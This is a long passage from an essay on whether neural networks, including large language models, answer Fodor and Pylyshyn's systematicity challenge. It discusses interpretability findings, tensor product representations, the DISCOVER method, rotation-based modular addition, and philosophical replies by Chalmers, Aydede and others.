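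Sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal methods can reportedly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Some brain regions seemed to respond to emotion because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper warns of the same mistake in research on neural networks and calls for researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives.

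### Whether features are the basic units

Some researchers doubt that features are the right units. Elhage and colleagues already had trouble defining them. They considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that seemed too broad. They also considered counting only what people can understand, but that would exclude anything a network discovers that we don't yet understand. They settled provisionally on properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

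*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes two claims. The weak claim, which the essay presents as well supported, is that networks store many features as directions. The strong claim is that they store all or nearly all features this way, so a complete dictionary of features would fully describe the model. Finding some features is little evidence for the strong claim.

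In one of the essay's examples, a model represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colour features with one of three shape features. A large enough autoencoder may learn nine directions, one for each combination, such as red triangle or blue circle, instead of the six that the model uses. A researcher who relied on those nine directions would conclude that the model's representations have no constituents, and would wrongly place the model under the first horn of the dilemma.

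The essay also borrows an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can have knowledge without storing it explicitly. For example, a collection of circuits and heuristics might together keep a chess-playing network's knight moves legal, with no feature representing the rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept this, since they allowed a classical machine to have its rules wired in. But other internal states can be explicit and still hard to find. A variable that counts how often a procedure has repeated a step corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so nobody could identify it from the texts in which it is active.

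More recently, several researchers have argued that ordinary neurons are better units than learned features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that the field misread its classic evidence. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which an image network seemed to store a car feature among neurons for dogs. On re-examination, no later neuron read the combination, so there was no hidden feature to recover. In a preliminary survey of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job when active in a given direction, positive or negative, and that another 7% have two related ones. A neuron's history explains many apparent mixtures. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself".

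Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, tested the idea on a newer Qwen model in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers raised its loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues still found some truly polysemantic neurons.

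Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view at Anthropic by looking at what neurons add to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to unrelated texts about the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" to the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

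These findings don't rule out superposition, because it may occur in one part of a transformer and not in another. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to, but not among the MLP neurons. The residual stream has to carry everything that later layers might need, so compression is more valuable there, while superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, large models mostly store features in superposition and compute with fairly dedicated neurons. They would then seldom use dense circuits like the one Newgas found, and there would be less reason to treat interference as part of their algorithms.

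The outcome of this dispute matters less to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument than to the people who build the tools. A neuron that adds "John" has no more constituents than a direction in a learned dictionary. Whether researchers start with a list of neurons or a list of directions, they would have to study how the listed items interact to find evidence of constituents, as in the example of colours and shapes.

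The two best-known teams in the field have moved away from complete decomposition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Google DeepMind team had shifted its focus from ambitious reverse engineering to problems directly relevant to safety. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and describing what models do at several levels of abstraction. These decisions were about usefulness and don't show that features are unreal. They do mean that nobody has a full account of a large model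 in terms of features, and that fewer people are now trying to produce one.

One newer method doesn't use a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions have revealed, for instance, what a model has inferred about a user's occupation. A language model would describe any state in sentences, whatever the state's structure, so the descriptions don't show that the model contains sentences with constituents, as a classicist might suppose. Training rewards descriptions from which the other copy can rebuild the activation, and this could work equally well whether or not the activation has parts.

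## Networks whose vectors approximate symbol structures

A network that stores several features by adding up their directions records which features are present but not how they are arranged. If it represents a sentence as the sum of its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector, because addition ignores order. Cognitive scientists call the problem of tying each element to its position the binding problem. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a version of it against microfeatures. Written symbols avoid it because each has its own place in the expression.

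Language models can tell who chased whom, so they must have some way of representing it. If they do this by building symbol structures, they fall under the second horn of the dilemma, and procedures such as rotation matter much less to the debate. The strongest evidence that they build such structures comes from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026). McCoy and colleagues replaced the internal vectors of many networks with vectors computed from a list of elements and positions, and the networks' behaviour hardly changed.

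### Binding and unbinding with tensor products

Their formula comes from Paul Smolensky, one of the co-authors, who introduced tensor product representations in the late 1980s. In this scheme, every filler (such as "cats") and every role (such as subject) has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of numbers, or matrix. The sum of these matrices represents the whole sentence.

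Two numbers per vector are enough for an example, if we leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences:

cats = (1, 3), dogs = (2, 1)

subject = (1, 1), object = (1, −1)

In the table, a semicolon separates the two rows of each matrix.

| Sentence | Subject pair | Object pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | [1, 1; 3, 3] | [2, −2; 1, −1] | [3, −1; 4, 2] |
| Dogs chase cats | [2, 2; 1, 1] | [1, −1; 3, −3] | [3, 1; 4, −2] |

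The first column of both sums is (3, 4), which we get by adding the two word vectors. The second column is the subject's vector minus the object's, so it differs between the sentences.

To find out who did the chasing, we multiply the matrix by a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Here that vector is (0.5, 0.5). For the first sentence, the two rows give

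3 × 0.5 + (−1) × 0.5 = 1

4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 3

The result, (1, 3), is the vector for "cats". Multiplying by (0.5, −0.5) instead gives (2, 1), the vector for "dogs". This step is called unbinding. The same two vectors work for every sentence of this form. Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, so adding a third role for the verb would require role vectors with at least three numbers.

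A network could also solve the binding problem with a separate direction for each combination, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. But a language model would then need an impractically large number of directions, as Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. With tensor products, the network uses the same vector for "cats" in every role.

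### The DISCOVER method

McCoy and colleagues' method, DISCOVER, tests whether a network's vectors have this form without assuming that anyone designed them that way. It has three steps.

1. Choose a set of fillers and roles for each input. For a list of letters, the fillers might be the letters and the roles their positions.
2. Fit the formula W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b to the network's own vectors. Here fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ is a filler bound to its role, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. Training finds the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b.
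3. Put the formula's vector in place of the network's own and check whether the rest of the network still produces the right output.

A network's vectors could easily fail to fit the formula. For instance, if the roles are positions counted from the left, the vectors for four lists must satisfy QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ, and an arbitrary code would not satisfy this equation.

The researchers began with small networks that reverse lists of up to six letters. The first part of each network compresses the list into a single vector, and the second part writes the output from that vector. When the formula used positions counted from both ends as roles, the second part produced the right output from the formula's vectors at least 99.98% of the time in all ten networks. A formula that recorded only which letters were present did poorly. Networks of four designs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists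 gave similar results, and the lowest average was 97.3%.

Having more roles doesn't guarantee a better fit. A scheme that identified each letter by its two neighbours had 729 roles but fit worse than the scheme that counted positions from both ends, which had 21. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, so that their original order didn't matter, a formula without positions worked fairly well. These networks seem to develop a strong code for order only when the task requires one.

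### Seven language models

A language model has a vector for each token but none for the whole sentence, so McCoy and colleagues studied the vector at the full stop, by which point the model has processed every word. They analysed Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. For each model, they trained a separate decoder to write out the preceding words from the full stop's vector, then gave the decoder the formula's vector instead.

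For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the formula used the roles of subject, verb and object, and the decoder made no mistakes with its vectors for any of the seven models. For more complicated sentences, word positions counted from both ends of the sentence worked much better than grammatical roles, even when the researchers trained the decoder to write out the sentence's grammatical structure. At the full stop, these models therefore seem to store something closer to a numbered list of words than to a syntax tree.

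The formula can leave out part of the vector even when the decoder's output matches closely. Zhang and McCoy fitted the same kind of formula to simple sentences in three language models and report only that it explained more than 60% of the variation in the full stop's vector. The remaining variation may be irrelevant to word order, or it may include information that the formula can't represent.

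### Editing GPT-OSS in four domains

The decoder was a new network, so these results show what the full stop's vector contains, but not what the language model uses. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, with tasks from arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They replaced the vectors for the problem in all 25 layers and let the model itself write the answer.

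The best roles were specific to each task, such as "second letter of the list named x". The researchers also assumed that each token's vector encodes all the tokens before it. GPT-OSS did almost as well with the formula's vectors as with its own; the largest drop was 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic. The researchers assigned the roles with their own parsing programs, which distinguished 3,771 roles for code, so some of the structure in the formula came from their analysis of the task.

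They then changed single parts of the representation. To replace one number with another, they subtracted the vector for the old number in its role and added the vector for the new one. For −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits succeeded 97.8% of the time. They also moved "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and GPT-OSS then treated the economists as polite. Across 31 types of edit, accuracy averaged 90.3%.

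Such edits might only change a word's place in the sequence, and not its place in the sentence's structure. The researchers tested this with pairs of sentences like these:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

Moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from the fifth word to the eighth in both sentences, but the grammatical change differs. For sentences of this kind, the edit designed for one sentence worked on the other at most 7% of the time. For sentences with relative clauses ("who advises the ambassador"), the edit designed for the other sentence sometimes worked, in one case 61% of the time. In all cases, edits worked at least 94% of the time on the sentences they were designed for. GPT-OSS therefore uses grammatical position in these tasks, though not always independently of word order.

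### New combinations and the exception of arithmetic

All these results are compatible with a code that has no general method of binding. McCoy and colleagues showed this with an artificial network in which every combination of letter and position had its own random vector. DISCOVER approximated that network almost perfectly, because the formula can fit each combination separately.

They therefore refitted the formula without certain combinations and tested it on inputs that contained them. For example, the fitting data might include C in other places and other letters in third place, but never C in third place. If the network combines letters and positions in a regular way, the formula can predict the missing vector. If every combination has an unrelated vector, the best strategy is to assign the leftover letters to the leftover places at random, which succeeds half the time with two new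 combinations and a sixth of the time with three. As expected, the formula failed this test on the artificial network. It did much better than chance on nearly all the letter networks and on all seven language models, except in some of their first layers.

The table shows the results for GPT-OSS with two new combinations, where chance is 0.5. The researchers used these combinations to tune the method.

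| Domain | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Work out a sum such as 7 + −6 × 3 | 0.43 |
| Logic | Choose the conclusion that follows from two premises | 0.94 |
| Code | Give the output of a short Python program | 1.00 |
| Language | Make an active sentence passive | 1.00 |
| Language | Put a past-tense sentence into the present | 1.00 |
| Language | Turn a statement into a yes/no question | 1.00 |

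On a separate set of combinations, arithmetic was again the only task in which the formula did not clearly beat chance.

The result is weak evidence that GPT-OSS treats words as symbols and numbers as something else, such as points on curves. It fits the evidence from Llama, where largely different neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds. But there are only ten digits, and the researchers withheld three of them from each of the three positions, so there were few examples to fit the formula to. A different choice of roles might also have worked better. And tensor products don't specify how the filler vectors are arranged. The vector for 7 could lie on a helix and still be bound to the role "first number", in which case the model could use binding to keep the numbers apart and rotation to add them.

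The test shows that GPT-OSS's code is regular, but not that the model can handle combinations it has never seen. The researchers withheld combinations only from the formula, and GPT-OSS had presumably seen most of them in training. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that networks often fail on new combinations. In one earlier study, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop a regular code only for the combinations in its training data. If so, the code would describe a systematic ability without explaining why the network has it.

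### Representation without processing

DISCOVER describes how a network represents its input, not how the network processes it. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks compute tensor products, and they compare their work to describing a finished feather without studying how feathers grow. They also leave the question of how later parts of a network use the structure to future research.

This matters because Fodor and Pylyshyn's second condition concerns operations. The edits show that GPT-OSS's answers depend on each filler and its role, but not how the model computes the answer from them. Given a vector that encodes −2, 3 and −4 in their roles, a model could apply a rule to the expression, combine the outputs of thousands of heuristic neurons, or rotate points on circles. The edits would have much the same effect in each case.

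In an abstract for a talk at the Australian National University, the philosopher Raphaël Millière suggests that attention allows transformers to combine vectors by "fuzzy variable binding", an alternative to classical variable binding. On this view, a theorist can accept that models bind fillers to roles but deny that they do so classically.

### Three positions on symbols in networks

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three views of how networks relate to symbol systems. Eliminativists think the success of networks lets us drop symbols from theories of cognition, except perhaps as a rough summary. Implementationalists, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, think a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. Limitivists think networks get closer to symbol systems as some quantity, such as the amount of training, approaches a limit, but that real networks only approximate them.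 Smolensky proposed this view in 1988.

The researchers reject eliminativism because changing the symbol-like parts of GPT-OSS's representations changes its behaviour in the expected way. They also reject implementationalism because the representations match symbol structures imperfectly. The edits work 90.3% of the time, and the researchers argue that they would always work in a true symbol system. But some of the failures could come from badly chosen roles or poorly fitted vectors rather than from the model itself.

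Their more interesting argument is based on the decoder for complicated sentences, which reproduced 71% of the sentences exactly from the real full-stop vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer. It reproduced 96% from the formula's vectors, although it was not trained on them. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors contain a noisy version of the structure and the formula's vectors a clean one. The decoder must have learned to rely on that structure, because otherwise it could not have decoded the formula's vectors so well.

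The improvement is not very surprising, because the formula receives the correct words and positions as input and can therefore restore information that the real vector has lost. Similarly, in modular addition, Nanda and colleagues' idealised cosines had a lower loss than the network they described, even though the cosines were not symbolic. The gain from 0.71 to 0.96 is good evidence that the formula captures what the decoder reads, but an idealised description can outperform a noisy network whether or not the description is symbolic.

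Whether limitivism is a real alternative depends on what the deviations do. If they are only noise, Fodor and Pylyshyn can treat them as performance errors and call the network an imperfect implementation. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the deviations are useful, perhaps because they help a network combine strict rules with statistical knowledge. If so, a purely symbolic description would leave out part of how the network succeeds. Their experiments don't test this, since a simple symbolic program could solve every task they used.

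### Whether the vectors have constituents

Even a perfect tensor product may not count as a classical symbol structure. The matrix for "cats chase dogs" was [3, −1; 4, 2], and none of its rows or columns is the vector for "cats" or "dogs". We can recover both words only if we know the role vectors. If the roles were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the fillers in the same matrix would be (3, 4) and (−1, 2).

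Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin raised this objection to Smolensky in 1990. Their definition of a constituent, quoted in Aydede's *Language of Thought* (1997), is as strict as the 1988 definition, so the words are not constituents of the matrix. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that a tensor product represents a structure without having one. They also argued that constituents that aren't there can't cause anything, so it would be "a miracle" if a network's behaviour depended on them.

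The philosopher Timothy van Gelder accepted that these codes lack classical constituents but denied that this was a defect. He distinguished concatenative compositionality, in which the whole literally contains its parts, from functional compositionality, which requires only reliable general procedures for building the whole from its parts and recovering the parts from the whole.

Gödel numbering, a method from mathematical logic that Aydede also discusses, is an example of functional compositionality. In a simplified version, A is 3 and B is 1, so "A&B" becomes 2³ × 3¹ = 24 and "B&A" becomes 2¹ × 3³ = 54. Every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so we can recover the parts and their order. But the numeral "24" contains neither "3" nor "1". On van Gelder's view, a network with functional compositionality could explain systematicity without being classical.

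### Chalmers's experiment

This reply works only if a network can use the structure without first unpacking it. Chalmers (1990), in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, tested this with 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their passive forms, such as "Michael is loved by John". One network learned to compress each sentence into 13 numbers and to restore the sentence from them. A second network then learned to turn the numbers for an active sentence into those for its passive form.

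Chalmers trained the second network on 75 pairs of sentences and tested it on the other 50. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence, and the reverse transformation also worked perfectly. The second network never extracted "John", "loves" or "Michael", so Chalmers denied that it implemented a classical algorithm, which would have to take the sentence apart first.

The experiment is a direct counterexample to the claim that only explicit constituents can support operations on structure, though a small one. With five words for each place and 75 random training pairs, the network had almost certainly seen every word in every place. The compressing network had also trained on all 250 sentences, including those in the test. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that this network generalised poorly when trained on only some of them. It attributes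 this to how Chalmers had coded the individual words, and reports perfect generalisation with a different code. According to the introduction to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it is generally unclear whether such early models met the 1988 challenge.

The 1988 argument would rule out even networks that implement classical systems, and Chalmers also traced this flaw to its treatment of distributed representations. Those networks spread their symbols over many nodes too, yet Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that the resulting representations have structure. Distributing a representation must therefore sometimes affect whether it has structure, and the 1988 paper doesn't show that this happens only in classical implementations.

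### Aydede's defence of a broader language of thought

Aydede agrees that such networks might work but denies that they would be an alternative to the classical view. On his account, a system has a language of thought if it meets the two conditions Fodor and Pylyshyn set in 1988, whether or not its complex representations literally contain their parts.

Aydede argues from formal logic. We can define a logic without choosing a notation, by listing its basic sentences, the operations that build complex sentences and the rules of inference. A notation is adequate if different sentences have different expressions and we can always recover how a sentence was built. Ordinary formulas meet these requirements by placing symbols side by side, and Gödel numbers meet them by encoding each sentence as a single number. Aydede concludes that whether a sentence's expression literally contains the expressions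 for its parts is a detail of the notation, like the choice of alphabet.

Aydede makes the same point about causes. A machine that applies rules to "A&B" responds to physical properties of the expression, such as its shape. Chalmers's network responds in the same way to the exact values of the 13 numbers, which differ systematically with the sentence's form and words and determine what the network does next. Fodor and McLaughlin's miracle therefore has an ordinary explanation. The arguments from systematicity and productivity require only the two conditions, so Aydede sees no reason to add a third about containment.

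Fodor and McLaughlin also pressed the 1988 objection that nothing in a network's architecture requires it to be systematic. Aydede answers, following Chalmers, that this objection would apply equally to classical systems, because we could always rewire a network that implements one so that it was no longer systematic. He argues that we should ask what a network guarantees once its wiring is in place, and leave it to evolution or learning to explain how the wiring arose. That answer is fair but incomplete. In McCoy and colleagues' experiments, the same architectures developed a strong code for order when they learned to copy lists and a much weaker one when they learned to sort them, so the training task explains much of how they represented order.

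The vectors in GPT-OSS have no constituents under the strict definition, so a procedure that operates on them directly would be non-classical. Under Aydede's definition, the same vectors would be a new kind of classical representation. Aydede's position is more persuasive about causes, since the edits to GPT-OSS show that an element can affect behaviour without occupying a separate part of the vector. But it makes it much easier for a network to count as classical. Fodor and Pylyshyn described constituency as a literal relation between parts and wholes, and a theory without this requirement predicts less about what researchers should find inside a network.

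Aydede's broader definition still requires complex representations that can themselves become parts of larger ones. Tensor products allow this, because a bound structure can fill another role, but McCoy and colleagues did not test it. Their formula uses a flat list of words with detailed role labels, so the words in "the polite economist" have different roles when the phrase is a subject than when it is an object. To move a relative clause, they had to edit each of its words separately, whereas a classical system could move the clause as a unit. Aydede doubted whether compressed codes could keep track of every part of long, nested expressions, and left the question to experiment.

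## Whether a non-classical algorithm escapes the dilemma

Whether GPT-OSS's codes for sentences are classical depends on how strictly one defines a constituent. The network that adds modulo 113 is a clearer test case, because its states lack constituents even under Aydede's broader definition. One cannot recover the two addends from the point that represents their sum. Yet the network adds by rotation, which is not the "mere associationism" to which *Connectionism and the language of thought* reduces the first horn of the dilemma.

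### The argument from the cases

The case for a third possibility has three premises.

1. The states that researchers recovered represent something the task is about. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's own criterion, an account of how such states are related is an account of cognition.
2. The states have no constituents for the procedure to act on, so the account is not classical.
3. Interventions show that the states drive the network's behaviour, so the account explains that behaviour and does not merely fit it.

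So some networks behave as they do because of an algorithm that is neither classical nor mere implementation, unless it implements a classical algorithm at a higher level. In the modular addition network, the only classical candidate is addition as a single basic operation, so we still need rotation to explain how the network adds. The premises are less secure for language models. For example, Llama's codes for single digits might be part of a classical procedure spread over several components.

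This conclusion is only about networks, but it matters to the 1988 argument because that argument works by ruling out alternatives. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* mentions an older result. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that two-layer perceptrons, a simple type of network, cannot compute "exactly one of the two inputs is on". Networks with an extra layer compute it easily. In the same way, we can infer little about networks that rotate points from the failure of networks that only pass activity between atomic nodes. One good counterexample shows that the 1988 argument didn't rule out every alternative, but it doesn't show that people think by rotating anything.

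### Running the algorithm on a classical computer

The rotation procedure can be written as four numbered steps that any programmer could code, and the networks in these studies all ran on ordinary digital hardware. A sceptic may therefore wonder what is non-classical about a procedure that a classical computer can carry out.

The objection rests on a confusion between simulating a procedure and having it as one's architecture. Fodor and Pylyshyn's own position depends on this distinction. They define a cognitive architecture as the basic operations and resources that apply to a system's representational states, roughly what a user's manual would describe. Their example is the VAX, a computer of the time. Electrically, it is a network of elements that pass excitation to one another and switch at a threshold, but at the level where it processes representations it is a conventional computer.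 The underlying network doesn't make the VAX connectionist, and by the same reasoning a neural network can run on a digital computer without being classical.

Suppose a laptop runs the rotation program on 5 + 4 modulo 7. It stores one coordinate of the point for 5 as the numeral −0.223 and multiplies by operating on the numeral's digits, so at this level it is classical. But the last digit represents three thousandths in the coordinate's value, not any part of the number 5. At the level where states represent the numbers being added, the operation is rotation. The classical symbol system is therefore implementing a non-classical algorithm.

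Rotation and column addition are different algorithms, rather than two ways of running the same one, because they go through different intermediate results and tend towards different mistakes. Fodor and Pylyshyn rightly insist that two makes of computer running the same program compute in the same way, so only a difference of algorithm counts as a different way of computing.

The objection does establish that the two kinds of system can compute the same functions, which neither side disputes. A classical theorist could add rotation to the basic operations of a symbol-processing machine, much as an engineer might add a chip for arithmetic. The machine as a whole would still be classical, but rotation would explain how it adds.

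### Labels that belong to the analyst

Fodor and Pylyshyn warned that the labels on a network's nodes have no effect on what it does. A critic can say the same about reverse engineering. Researchers labeled certain directions in the modular addition network "cos(w(a+b))", but the network would run the same way with any other label.

Part of the 1988 warning supports the non-classical account. We should not read the structure of "a+b" into the point for a sum, just as we should not read the structure of "A&B" into a node labeled that way. This is the second premise. The rest of the warning threatens the first premise, because the states might represent nothing and their meaning might exist only in the researchers' notes.

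The label's origin matters here. In a footnote, Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss a theorem-proving network whose designer used the labels to decide how to wire it, so the labels affected how the machine was built, though not how it ran. Nobody wired the modular network to fit a label; researchers proposed the label afterwards. Removing the labelled directions could have shown that the label was wrong by leaving the network's answers intact, but it made the network do worse than guessing.

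Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, adopt two conditions from recent philosophical work. For a state to represent something, the state must help cause the system's behaviour concerning that thing, and the system's use of the state must explain why the behaviour succeeds. They use these conditions because it is too easy to find information in a complex system. An informed observer could detect jet streams in a climate model's output, but that doesn't show that the model has a variable for them.

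Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers first trained linear probes to read from its activations whether each square held a black or a white disc, and these probes did badly. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, were almost perfect, so these labels matched the way the network stored the board much better than "black" and "white" did. When researchers altered the stored state of a square, the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

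The philosopher Martin Davies described tacit knowledge of a rule, which lies between following an explicit rule and merely behaving as if one did. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule when a causal structure inside it corresponds to that rule. For example, the behavior of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may fit both a rule about pointed and floppy ears and a rule about slit and round pupils. Evidence about the network's internal structure can decide which rule it tacitly knows. Davies thought that neural networks could not have tacit knowledge, but Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can. One piece of evidence is an experiment in which researchers changed a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Berlin. The model then wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. Budding calls the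 evidence convincing but preliminary.

Interventions do not settle whether the modular network's states stand for numbers or only for positions in a cycle, and more than one reconstruction can fit the same small network. Classical symbols have a similar problem, because a classical machine responds to the form of its symbols and would run the same way if they stood for something else. Classical and non-classical accounts both need a theory of what gives internal states their meaning, so the lack of one is no special reason to reject the first premise.

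### Systematicity from training

Defenders of the classical view want the architecture itself to guarantee systematicity, and this demand is harder to meet. The network trained on modular addition adds by rotation only because its training went well; with too few examples, the same architecture would have just memorised sums.

Goodale and Mascarenhas's four-sentence language raises the questions of why a particular mind has all four sentences and why every mind of that kind does. A lookup table explains neither. Rotation explains the individual case, because the network has no separate entry for 5 + 4 that could be missing while 6 + 3 is present. To make it fail on that sum alone, someone would have to add an exception to the procedure. Rotation doesn't explain why every such network would learn the procedure, which is a question about training.

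Goodale and Mascarenhas also show that good behaviour can be misleading. They tested the model version that Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic. Its nonsense words can be translated as "surround" (put one disc on both sides of another), "after" (reverse the order of two parts) and "thrice". In one test, the model learned the word for a colour, say blue, only on its own and then had to use it in combinations. The correct output for "red surround blue after blue thrice" is three blue discs followed by red, blue and red.

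Across all the ways of assigning words to colours, the model was right 46% of the time. Another 24% of its answers fitted an unintended second way of grouping the words. The model's earlier success with "blue surround blue after blue thrice" in the same grammars was weak evidence that it grouped words correctly, because that string gives six blue discs under either grouping.

The model's accuracy depended on details that should not matter. It got the harder string right 62% of the time when green was the new colour, but only 16% when yellow was. Shuffling the order of the examples raised overall accuracy to 64%. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a model on data that excluded rules producing four discs. It could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although its training included shorter and longer repetitions. They did not test people on these new problems, so the contrast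 with human learners is a prediction, though a very plausible one.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* found another weakness in the original tests. Apart from the particular words and colours, 179 of the 200 test episodes used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training. The model may have relied partly on remembering patterns of rules and filling in the new words. In the worst episode it got only 41% of the problems right, and it often treated the word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice".

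These failures are not evidence against rotation, which researchers found by examining the inside of a different network. But they do explain why one systematic network is not enough to contradict the 1988 argument. According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, the argument sets no limit on what networks can implement, but a training method that reliably produced compositional abilities would contradict it.

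Fodor and McLaughlin made a similar demand in 1990, when they asked how it could be a law that minds are systematic. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, accepted the demand but divided it in two. Connectionists must first identify a property that makes any network with it systematic. They must then explain why development leads to that property from any reasonable starting point and in any reasonable environment. Chalmers thought connectionists had done the first part but not the second, because psychologists understood little about development.

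Modular addition now provides a small example of both parts. The property is a set of periodic codes combined by rotation or a closely related operation. As for development, training with weight decay led to the algorithm fairly regularly, but only when the network saw enough of the possible pairs. In the main experiment of Nanda and colleagues, it saw 30% of them, a far larger share than anyone hears of the sentences of English. Chalmers concedes the same limitation in the network that turned active sentences into passive ones, which trained on more than half of the possible sentences.

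Chalmers blames the failure of simple networks on anchoring, in which a concept is tied to fixed nodes and so cannot move to a different place in a structure. The transformer architecture removes part of this obstacle because it uses the same embedding for a word wherever the word occurs. But the modular network had shared embeddings while it was still memorising, so shared embeddings are not sufficient. The only guarantee in the networks of He and colleagues is that the order of the numbers makes no difference. Applied to sentences, that guarantee would prevent a network from distinguishing "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

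The objection defeats the claim that neural networks in general explain systematicity, but not the narrower claim that a non-classical algorithm can explain a particular network's systematic ability. Goodale and Mascarenhas's conclusion is about networks with generic architectures, which leaves open whether a more constrained non-classical design could guarantee systematicity.

### Finite arithmetic and open-ended thought

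The argument from systematicity does not require unlimited thought, so a network that handles only 113 numbers can still be relevant to it. When Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a connectionist who claims to explain everything "up to language", they appealed to what animals can learn about squares and triangles, which is also a finite ability.

The lack of nested structure is a more serious limit than the finite range. In principle, rotation can be repeated for any number of inputs, turning the point for a by b, then by c, and so on. But (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) end at the same point, so the result doesn't show how the numbers were grouped. The same is true of every mathematical group, even those where order matters, such as rearrangements of cards. Grouping does matter in thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn mention the difference between believing that John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally and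 believing that Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary. Training cannot make a single group operation distinguish such beliefs, so an account of them needs either constituents or another kind of non-classical operation.

Chalmers replies to this objection with a parody. Two behaviourists, Fido and Pavlovian, tell the first cognitive psychologists that they must either ignore conditioning, and so have a defective theory, or explain it, and so merely implement behaviourism. The behaviourists mistakenly treat conditioning as the whole of the mind. Chalmers thinks classicists treat compositionality the same way, though it seems relatively unimportant in perception, motor control, memory and judgements of similarity.

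The reply is sound, but it comes close to the last of the four options Fodor and Pylyshyn left open, which is to use networks only for a few processes such as statistical inference. Exact addition and comparing a character count with a line width are not statistical inference in any ordinary sense, so non-classical algorithms cover more than Fodor and Pylyshyn expected, though they may still leave out much of what people do with sentences.

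### Implementation that matters to psychology

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accept that connectionism is a theory of implementation but deny that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. They argue against the assumption that one can explain cognition without considering the machinery that carries it out.

Chater and Oaksford's simplest example is speed. Neurons are slow, so the brain seems to have time for only about a hundred sequential steps in a mental act that takes less than a second. One way to add two numbers is by counting, repeatedly subtracting 1 from the second and adding 1 to the first until the second is 0. This method would need a million steps to add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000, which most people can do in under a second. Fodor and Pylyshyn had answered that the hundred-step limit rules out only the absurd idea that brains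 implement a cognitive architecture the way electronic computers do. Chater and Oaksford reply that even a limit a hundred times higher would still exclude the counting method.

They are right that facts about hardware can eliminate a psychological hypothesis, but this one does not help us decide between classical and non-classical methods. Column addition needs only seven columns for these numbers, and a trained network uses the same number of layers for every problem.

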